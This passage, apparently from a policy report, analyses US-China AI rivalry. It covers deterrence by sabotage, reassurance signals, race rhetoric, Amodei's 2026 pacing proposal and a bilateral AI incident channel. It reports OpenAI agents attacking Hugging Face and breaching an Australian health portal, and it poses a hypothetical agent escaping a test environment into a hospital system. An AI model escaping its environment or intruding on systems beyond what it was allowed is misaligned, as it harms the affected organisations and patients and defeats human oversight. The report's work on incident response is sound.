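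Delaney splits the prediction behind MAIM into three premises, with China as the country threatening sabotage. The percentages are his own estimates, and each assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
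| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The premises also affect one another, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects fierce retaliation.

People who accept Delaney's estimates may still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence is impossible without a long pause might accept a risk of war to get that pause, while someone who fears nuclear war more would not. The two strategies also call for conflicting practical measures. A supporter of MAIM would keep data centres away from cities and important military sites, and would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could still monitor the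 work and interfere with it. A supporter of an American race would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Combining the two would mean paying for defences against the attacks that MAIM relies on for stability.

Covert cyber sabotage that causes delays is the most plausible part of MAIM, because states already hack each other and might carry out such sabotage even without a doctrine. The case for openly threatening to strike data centres is much weaker because, without verification, a state would be as likely to threaten a frightened rival as an ambitious one.

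### A truce between close competitors

Goldstein and Salib argue that the closer the race, the stronger the case for stopping it. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may want to run, but two runners who start side by side would do better to call off the race.

Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each further gain is worth more than the one before. For example, AI that is 5 per cent better might bring a 5 per cent advantage, while AI that is 10 per cent better brings 20 per cent. They infer that two countries in a near tie gain least from investing in the race, especially since each can match what the other spends.

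This works if the countries consider only the next step. A country that looks further ahead will value the first 5 points partly because they bring the next 15 within reach, and it will fear letting its rival take them. So momentum can make a close race more frightening, even though both sides would be better off not racing.

The truce suits two security-seeking states, and it could also suit a greedy state that dislikes risk and thinks it might lose, but it suits a confident leader less well. Goldstein and Salib proposed it in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's r1 model had made the race look close. The rule on rented chips could now widen the American lead. Washington may see that as a reason to keep racing, and Beijing may suspect that any truce it is offered would keep it in second place.

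One proposed partial solution is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. Both countries would get its best systems at the same time, so neither would be stuck behind the other. But the laboratory would have to remain the best in the world, or each government would worry that the other was racing in secret. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which makes the proposal a good test of American aims but an unlikely first step.

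### Investing in defence and safety alone

A government can also reduce its losses without waiting for its rival to act. Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to damage by dispersing and protecting data centres, securing critical infrastructure, and preparing to keep services running after an attack.

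*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal, modelled on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that can ride out whatever its rival does with AGI has less reason to strike first or to panic about coming second. In the terms of the stag hunt, a resilient country loses less if it shows restraint and its rival does not.

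Safety can also be a competitive advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, a country with slightly weaker models could do better than its rival if it had fewer disasters. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and treats preparing for failures as part of competing well.

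These proposals depend least on knowing the rival's motives. Good defences frustrate a greedy state and do little to frighten a security-seeking one, so they belong in almost any mixture. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, and his strategy would be far less adequate if one country suddenly pulled ahead. Resilience at home also cannot prevent a rival's laboratory from losing control of a system powerful enough to harm everyone.

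### Signals that a hostile state would not send

Reassurance works only if the rival believes it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explains how states that begin with little trust can build some. One state makes a gesture that leaves it somewhat vulnerable. For the other side to learn anything from it, the gesture has to be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk but large enough that an untrustworthy one would refuse.

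A good signal gives up something that matters much more to a state planning to take advantage of its rival than to one seeking security. In the earlier games, joint racing was worth 2 to both kinds of state. A security-seeking state that wins its rival's trust can move to joint restraint, worth 4, so it gains 2. A greedy state that wins the same trust can race alone, worth 5, so it gains 3. If the gesture lowers each state's payoff by 2.5, only the greedy state will make it, so a large sacrifice alone does not make a gesture convincing. If it lowers the security-seeking state's payoff by 1 and the greedy state's by 4, only the security-seeking state will make it.

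Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed many more missiles than the United States. The next year he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. He thereby gave up the means of attacking western Europe, which a leader planning an attack would have kept. Soviet economic weakness complicates the case, since a state that can no longer afford its forces may cut them without changing its aims.

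Several possible gestures in the AI rivalry can be judged in the same way:

| Gesture | What a greedy state would lose | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Promising not to attack the other side's AI projects | Nothing, until it breaks the promise | Cheap talk |
| Agreeing to hold talks on AI | Very little | Cheap talk |
| Publishing a rule that a model must not help overthrow foreign governments | Very little, if its developer can secretly change the rule | Cheap talk unless outsiders can check |
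| Selling a rival older chips at a profit | Some of its lead, offset by revenue and influence | Weak |
| Naming a sufficient lead, then easing chip controls after reaching it | A chance to extend the lead until nobody can resist | Costly |
| Letting the rival verify that no secret project is using the largest data centres | The secrecy it needs for a surprise breakthrough | Costly |
| Giving up mineral controls permanently | Its best means of economic coercion | Costly, but perhaps too risky for a frightened state |

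Verbal assurances can be useful, though it is a mistake to expect them to change a rival's view of one's aims. Mazarr accepts that promises not to attack would be weak on their own because the United States and China trust each other so little, but he sees them as a base for further measures.

Some costly gestures would be available to only one side. The leader can offer to limit its lead, which the follower cannot do. China could offer access to its data centres or more reliable supplies of minerals. But because it has a smaller stock of chips, it may fear that inspections would reveal weakness, in which case refusing them would be poor evidence of greed.

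A good offer is valuable even when the reply is imperfect evidence of the rival's motives. In the earlier example, a greedy state would reject a safe, verifiable agreement 80 per cent of the time and a security-seeking state 20 per cent. If a government starts with a 35 per cent probability that its rival is greedy, a rejection raises this to about 68 per cent, which makes pressure best in the illustration above, and an acceptance lowers it to about 12 per cent, which makes reassurance best. Choosing a policy after seeing the reply reduces the expected loss from 3.35 to 2.56, so the offer is worth making if it adds less than about 0.8 to the expected loss.

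### Starting with small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a way to begin when neither side will risk a large gesture. He set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state using it would:

- Announce that it intends to reduce tension, and describe each step before taking it.
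- Take a small step on schedule, without waiting for a bargain, and make sure the rival can check it.
- Invite the rival to respond, but leave it to choose how.
- Continue with a few more steps even if the first reply is disappointing.
- Take larger steps if the rival reciprocates, and resist firmly if it tries to take advantage.

Throughout, the state keeps the forces it needs to defend itself. Announcing each step in advance also makes the rival less likely to misread restraint as hostility, a danger Acemoglu and Wolitzky analysed.

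Supporters of Osgood's method often cite the events of 1963. In June, President Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two governments soon agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders eight months before the speech, so they may have been ready to agree without the method.

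Osgood's and Kydd's arguments conflict somewhat, because a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough for a greedy state to copy. Early reciprocation is therefore weak evidence that a rival is not greedy. The evidence becomes stronger as the steps grow and each side gives up more. Increasing the steps gradually also helps with a rival that is both insecure and greedy, because a government can reduce the rival's fear a little at a time and stop before offering anything that would tempt it.

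Either side could go first. Washington could exempt a clearly civilian class of chips from its licence rules for six months and invite Beijing to reciprocate in some way, or Beijing could speed up its approvals of magnet exports. The truce since 2025 also uses temporary steps, but as part of a bargain in which each side expects something in return for what it gives. This bargain has limited the damage but has given neither side much reason to revise its view of the other.

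### Recognising a mistaken policy

A government that waits for certainty will usually notice its mistakes late. Most of them would leave some trace in the rival's replies or in its own reasoning:

| Error | How it would show itself |
|---|---|
| Pressing a security-seeking rival | Its countermeasures grow after each new restriction and ease after real relief, while officials at home cite the countermeasures as a reason for more pressure |
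| Conceding to a greedy rival | It credits its own threats, makes larger demands and gives nothing in return |
| Offering only cheap reassurance | Summits go well, but neither side changes its spending, secrecy or controls |
| Running a mixture that contradicts itself | The rival treats the threats as the real policy and the offers as a trick, or expects one agency to reverse what another has promised |
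| Reading every act as hostile | Officials explain both a rival's build-up and its restraint as parts of the same plan, and cannot name anything that would change their minds |
| Assuming that one policy's failure vindicates the other | A government swings from threats to concessions, or back, without evidence that the new policy suits the rival any better |

Washington's H200 licences and its later rule on rented chips may be signs of a contradictory mixture. Beijing could interpret them as a deliberate combination of firmness and restraint, or as the work of agencies that disagree. If American officials want the first interpretation, they need to tell Beijing which restrictions they intend to keep and what would lead them to lift the others.

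## Choosing how to describe the threat

Governments explain their AI policies mainly to their own legislators, companies and voters, but their rivals listen too. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that when American AI companies warn Washington about China, Chinese leaders also hear them. Such warnings are a form of threat framing, the public description of AI or a rival's AI programme as a danger to national security or survival. A speech can win funding at home and also alarm the rival, so the speaker has to consider what the rival government will conclude from it.

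### Three different warnings

Public warnings about AI tend to mix the claims that the rival is dangerous, that falling behind is dangerous, and that AI itself endangers both countries. In the stag hunt, these claims change different parts of each country's calculation.

Calling the rival dangerous mainly affects trust. A security-seeking government that is called an enemy will expect less restraint from the speaker and prepare for hostility. A greedy government will learn that the speaker is alert and may resist, which could deter it if the speaker is strong enough to do so.

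The claim that falling behind is dangerous makes restraining alone look worse to both sides, because if second place means permanent subjection for the speaker, it does for the listener too. In the earlier example, lowering the value of restraining alone from 1 to −5 raised the trust needed for restraint from 50 to 87.5 per cent. A greedy listener also learns how large a prize the speaker expects the winner to get.

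Warning that AI endangers both countries affects how likely a government thinks a loss of control is. The warning can persuade a security-seeking government to hold back, provided it thinks its own laboratories could lose control too. If it thinks only foreign laboratories are careless, it may race harder.

| Warning | A security-seeking listener | A greedy listener |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival is dangerous** | Expects hostility and prepares for it | Expects resistance and may hold back |
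| **Falling behind is dangerous** | Fears second place and races | Sees a larger prize and races |
| **AI endangers both countries** | May restrain itself if it expects the speaker to do the same | May race while the speaker slows down, unless it believes that it is in danger too |

The warning about falling behind is the riskiest of the three because it gives both kinds of government a reason to race. It is also among the most useful in domestic politics because it lets officials present almost any spending request as a matter of survival.

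The word "existential" can blur these differences. Xiao urges both countries not to describe their competition as an existential struggle, but also wants them to discuss how to prevent existential risks from AI. These positions are consistent, because the first concerns a danger each country poses to the other and the second a danger they share.

### How a race narrative can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

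The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose each government thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to restrain itself. With the original payoffs, each needs only 50 per cent confidence to hold back, so both do. Washington then prepares for a race and announces that the loser will never recover. If Beijing believes this, it now needs 87.5 per cent confidence to hold back, so it starts to race, even if its view of American intentions hasn't changed. The American preparations will probably reduce its trust as well. Officials in Washington see the new Chinese data centres and conclude that they were right to prepare for a race.

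Werner adds that a government convinced it could never catch up might try to stop the race, for instance by disrupting chip production or moving against Taiwan. A warning that the winner will take everything could therefore provoke an attack as well as a race.

The American "missile gap" shows how such a belief can outlast the evidence for it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, John F. Kennedy and other politicians warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built quickly, and by about 1970 it had the lead in intercontinental missiles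 that American politicians had feared. Its build-up had other causes too, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

The cause of a Chinese race would be just as hard to establish. *The Triple Risk*, by Rendall and his colleagues, argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. If China did race later, supporters of the narrative would claim to have predicted it, and critics would blame them for causing it. The best evidence for the critics' view would be internal Chinese documents giving American plans as a reason for racing.

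Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects debate inside China. In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan while experts were meeting in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how a slogan could weaken the position of the Chinese officials and experts most likely to favour restraint.

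### Who promotes the narrative

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the race narrative as a risk separate from an actual race, though they accepted that the narrative partly reflected real changes in strategy. In a later paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the stronger forms of the narrative are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". He also found that many of its prominent promoters stood to gain from it through investments, looser regulation or political influence.

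A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, *When the Chips Are Down*, follows these promoters in more detail. Transformer's article draws on it for several examples:

- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
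- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022.
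- OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The method traces speeches, testimony, advertisements, lobbying, funding and job moves, and compares them with changes in policy and with China's own plans. This provides good evidence of who used the narrative and what they asked for, but weaker evidence that these people changed policy, because officials may have reached the same view on their own after reading Chinese plans or intelligence reports. It also cannot show whether the speakers believed what they said, and Transformer accepts that some have legitimate concerns.

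Famous examples also don't show how common the narrative is in each country. A stronger test would be to sample speeches and official documents from both countries by a fixed rule and have people who don't know the hypothesis classify them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that governments and companies use the race as a reason to resist regulation in both China and the United States. In September 2026, the Chinese minister of state security also promoted a race narrative when he called AI the main battleground of the rivalry. The claim that such language is almost entirely Western is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

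This research may have conflicts of interest. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported RAND and another research centre that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. Coefficient Giving has therefore funded both people who promoted a tougher policy and a publication that criticises it.

### Groups that gain from exaggeration

The political scientist Jack Snyder explained how narrow interests can distort a country's foreign policy in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Some groups gain a lot from confrontation, while its burdens are spread thinly across everyone else. These groups often also know more than the public about the supposed threat, so they have both a motive and an opportunity for threat inflation, or presenting a threat as greater than the evidence supports.

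Snyder found that coalitions make this worse. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which antagonised Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. Each group backed the other's project in return for support for its own, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either had wanted. The groups justified these policies with stories about encirclement and the benefits of toughness, which later leaders came to believe.

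The American AI industry resembles this coalition in some ways. Defence contractors invoke China to sell software to the military, OpenAI does so to argue for looser regulation, and Anthropic does so to justify chip controls. If Washington grants all three requests, Beijing will see a single hostile programme, even though nobody planned one. The resemblance is limited because the companies also disagree publicly. Nvidia calls the chip controls misguided, and its arguments give Congress a reason to question Anthropic's. Snyder thought that democracies are less prone to ruinous expansion partly because the people it would hurt can challenge the myths used to justify it.

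Some groups, such as Nvidia, profit instead from playing a threat down. Both kinds of interest surely exist in China too. A security ministry gains influence when leaders fear American AI, and a company that needs Nvidia's chips has reason to calm them. Outsiders can see much less of these arguments in China, so researchers will tend to find more threat inflation in the United States.

A warning can be true even if some people gain from it. British aircraft manufacturers profited from rearmament in the 1930s, but the threat from Germany was real. Knowing who gains is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, though whether the warning is true still depends on that evidence.

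### The cost of playing down a threat

Under the deterrence model, too little alarm can be as harmful as too much. Democracies rarely pay for defences against a danger that their leaders won't mention. In November 1936, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that nothing would have made him more certain to lose an election than campaigning earlier for rearmament against Germany. Britain rearmed late partly because its leaders were reluctant to argue for it. An ambitious government may also conclude that a rival that minimises the danger will not resist.

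The same worry applies to AI. Leavy (2026) expressed it in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises the race narrative but still thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression. Werner accepts that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed to AI and Washington lagged behind, but in 2024 she did not think this was the case and estimated that China was about a year behind.

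This argument supports specific warnings much better than general ones. Deterrence depends on a rival knowing which acts will bring a response, and a statement like "America must win" doesn't identify any. In May 2023, American and allied agencies published the techniques used in the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign so that companies could look for intruders on their networks. The warning helped defenders and showed Beijing that the campaign had been detected, and neither effect required anyone to believe that second place in AI would be fatal.

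Governments can also brief legislators and infrastructure companies privately, which alarms the rival less. But private briefings make it harder for outsiders to catch exaggeration. Belief in the missile gap persisted partly because the best evidence against it was secret.

### Words beside chip controls and spending

A sceptic could answer that governments respond to their rivals' actions and largely ignore their rhetoric. Events since 2022 give this view considerable support. Beijing banned mineral exports one day after Washington's chip restrictions of December 2024, and no American slogan has produced a comparable reply. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* likewise attributes a snowball effect to American controls and China's responses rather than to rhetoric.

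Words and actions can also conflict. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that Washington published an action plan titled "Winning the Race" around the time it decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. A Chinese official who looked only at the title would have missed that the controls were being relaxed.

But words can change the meaning of an ambiguous action, as they may have done with the H20. In July 2025, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers, so the remarks may only have strengthened a decision it was already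 inclined to make. Even so, Lutnick had presented a concession as a way to make China dependent, which made it much less useful as reassurance.

A government's words probably matter least when its action has only one plausible purpose. They matter more for AI than for most weapons, because outsiders can rarely tell what a data centre or a model is for. They also shape later actions, since a government that has told voters that coming second to a rival would be ruinous will find it hard to accept a limit on its lead.

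### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow down improvements in AI. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents had shown what misaligned systems could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

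He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

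Amodei's essay contains all three warnings. Most of its argument is about a danger that AI poses to everyone, but he also promises that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and warns against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

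A security-seeking Chinese government could agree with him about the shared danger and still reject the plan, which asks China to cooperate last while the United States keeps its lead and the controls that help preserve it. Bauschard notes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American one. If a rival's lead is that dangerous, Chinese officials have the same reason to fear America's. A greedy Chinese government might see a chance to catch up while American companies slowed down.

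Amodei reasonably argues that if China is greedy, giving up the lead would remove the margin that lets American companies slow down safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments had agreed to set up. But neither his summary of the plan nor these conditions specify how large a lead would be enough, so Beijing cannot tell when the pressure would end.

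The interests of Anthropic's chief executive deserve the same scrutiny as those of other promoters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing down. A slower race and restrictions on Chinese competitors could both help the leader. But Anthropic also agreed to let outsiders inspect its work whether or not its rivals did the same, and those evaluators could find things that embarrass it. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, so readers can check the claims about dangerous agents separately.

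Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, but Donald Trump rejected it. Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is the warning about falling behind in its simplest form. He may have been speaking mainly to American voters and companies, but Beijing gives the president's words more weight than a company's essay, and they made Amodei's third step look less likely.

China's foreign ministry criticised fearmongering and confrontation. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Its objection did not address whether AI was dangerous. The newspaper seems to have reacted more to the conditions about America's lead than to the warning about shared risk.

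These replies are weak evidence of China's motives, because a greedy government and a security-seeking one would both oppose a plan that kept them behind. If a greedy government would criticise the proposal 90 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 80 per cent, the criticism should raise an analyst's probability that China is greedy from 35 per cent to only about 38 per cent. The public replies also don't show what officials said in private. Later that month the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, so the hostile language did not prevent all cooperation.

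Washington could learn more from China's reply if its offer kept the warnings separate. The offer would describe only the danger of losing control of AI, propose a limit that both countries could verify, and state what Washington would do in return.

### Checking a warning before publishing it

Anyone drafting a public warning about AI or a rival's AI programme can test it in seven steps:

1. **Identify the claim.** Decide whether the warning concerns the rival, falling behind or AI itself. Remove any claim that the evidence doesn't support.
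2. **Make it specific.** Name the act or capability that causes concern, how certain the evidence is, and what would show the warning to be wrong.
3. **Ask who gains.** Include the speaker's own organisation, and have someone with no stake in the outcome check the evidence.
4. **Read it from the rival's capital.** Ask someone who knows that government to read the draft first as a frightened official and then as an ambitious one. If both would race, rewrite it.
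5. **Compare it with policy.** The rival will set the words beside export controls, budgets and deployments, and will probably believe those first.
6. **State the way out.** Say what the rival could do to make the threat or restriction unnecessary.
7. **Record the starting point.** Before publication, write down what the rival is already doing and what it is likely to do if nobody issues the warning. If the prediction later comes true, this record will help to show whether the warning contributed to it.

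## Designing talks and agreements under mistrust

A government alarmed by something its rival has said or done can reply with a countermeasure or ask for an explanation. Talks make it easier to ask, and agreements can limit what each side has to fear, but either can also make a rivalry worse.

### How coordination calms or inflames a rivalry

Coordination helps most when two governments are misreading each other. If Beijing learns within hours that a strange intrusion was an accident, it has less reason to retaliate. Talks can also help against a greedy state, because they let a government say clearly which acts it will resist. Talking is not in itself a concession, so the deterrence model gives no reason to refuse it.

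The side that is behind may see an offer as a trick to freeze the other side's lead. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, which the American government saw as a demand to disarm in return for a promise. Soviet leaders thought Baruch's plan would preserve the American monopoly while inspectors stopped Soviet research. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too. Beijing's newspapers described Amodei's proposal to pace AI development much as Soviet leaders had seen the Baruch plan, as a way to preserve an American lead.

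Inspections can also do harm. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A state that expects this will refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow flights over each other's territory, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea as spying. Soviet secrecy later made it easier for Americans to believe in the missile gap.

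When talks fail, each side may take the failure as proof of the other's bad faith. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss the naval race. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, but Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack. Germany went ahead with its new ships, and each government came away more suspicious of the other. Failed talks do not always deepen mistrust, however. Reagan and Gorbachev left their 1986 summit in Reykjavik without a deal but signed a missile treaty the next year.

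| Effect | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of cheating** | Both sides may abandon an agreement that both want to keep | The fear is justified, because the ambitious state signed in order to cheat |
| **Inspection exposes secrets** | The host feels more vulnerable and refuses access or arms | The ambitious state uses what it sees to find targets |
| **An offer looks weak** | Not expected from a frightened rival | The rival demands more |
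| **An offer looks like a trick to freeze a lead** | The weaker side suspects it and races harder | The weaker side may only be looking for an excuse to keep racing |
| **Talks fail** | Each side sees proof of hostility, often wrongly | The failure reveals a conflict that already existed |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

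On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding included no way to verify compliance and covered only nuclear weapons. Xiao still considers it a valuable precedent because it shows that the two countries can agree on something vital despite their national security concerns.

Donald Trump then agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue. The first round took place that September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the round.

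Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published almost identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold another round of talks in November and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless while Trump uses his term for all AI, but if the term had its usual meaning, the channel would not yet cover any incidents, because no superintelligent system exists.

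On 10 November Bessent announced in New York that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that he planned to pursue both subjects at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

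Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement released after the meeting includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

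The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and prepared it through the same trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. This arrangement helps because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it by only two months. If it collapses in January, the AI dialogue could stop as well, just when both sides need it. A written rule that the incident channel stays open when trade talks break down would remove much of this risk.

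### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and enters the booking system of a Chinese hospital group. The hospital's engineers can see that the intruder is using American servers but cannot tell whether it belongs to a company, a criminal or the US government.

The example is realistic. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A Chinese agent could just as easily enter an American system, and the channel would have to work the same way.

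**Domestic reporting.** A government cannot warn its rival about an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even strict rules may be slow to produce a warning. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. A company with 24 hours to report such a discovery could therefore comply and still give notice ten days after the attack began. So the victim also needs to be able to use the channel, to send traces of the intrusion and ask whether the agent is one of the other country's.

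Triolo expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be one likely trigger for notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a hospital's booking system, Washington would give notice as soon as it knew under Triolo's threshold, but could wait until patients were losing treatment under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm officials with reports of agents probing websites.

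Two levels of notification would probably work better than one. Technical staff could exchange lists of minor intrusions every week and send urgent notices only about intrusions into hospitals, power grids and similar systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

**Technical contacts.** Triolo suggests dedicated staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to be available at any hour, speak both languages, and have permission to share basic facts without first asking a minister. Regular drills would show whether messages get through. The two militaries had a telephone link in February 2023, but after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that month, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

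**Protection of sensitive information.** In the hospital case, a useful notice would give the time of the escape, the accounts and addresses the agent was using, whether it was still running, and how to shut it out. It could leave out the model's weights, its training methods and the purpose of the test. How the agent got in is harder to handle. The hospital needs to know this to repair its software, but either government's hackers could use the same flaw elsewhere. The governments could promise to use such details only for containment, though neither could fully check that the other did. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

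#### What silence would mean

A channel also changes how a government interprets silence. Suppose Chinese officials find the agent and think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it deliberately. They expect Washington to give prompt notice of 80 per cent of accidents and to falsely report 20 per cent of deliberate operations as accidents. The first row of the table shows how receiving or not receiving a notice should change their estimate. In the second row, they expect prompt notice of only 40 per cent of accidents, because companies are slow to discover them.

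| Accidents that bring prompt notice | Chance of a deliberate attack after a notice | Chance of a deliberate attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 40% | 18% | 36% |

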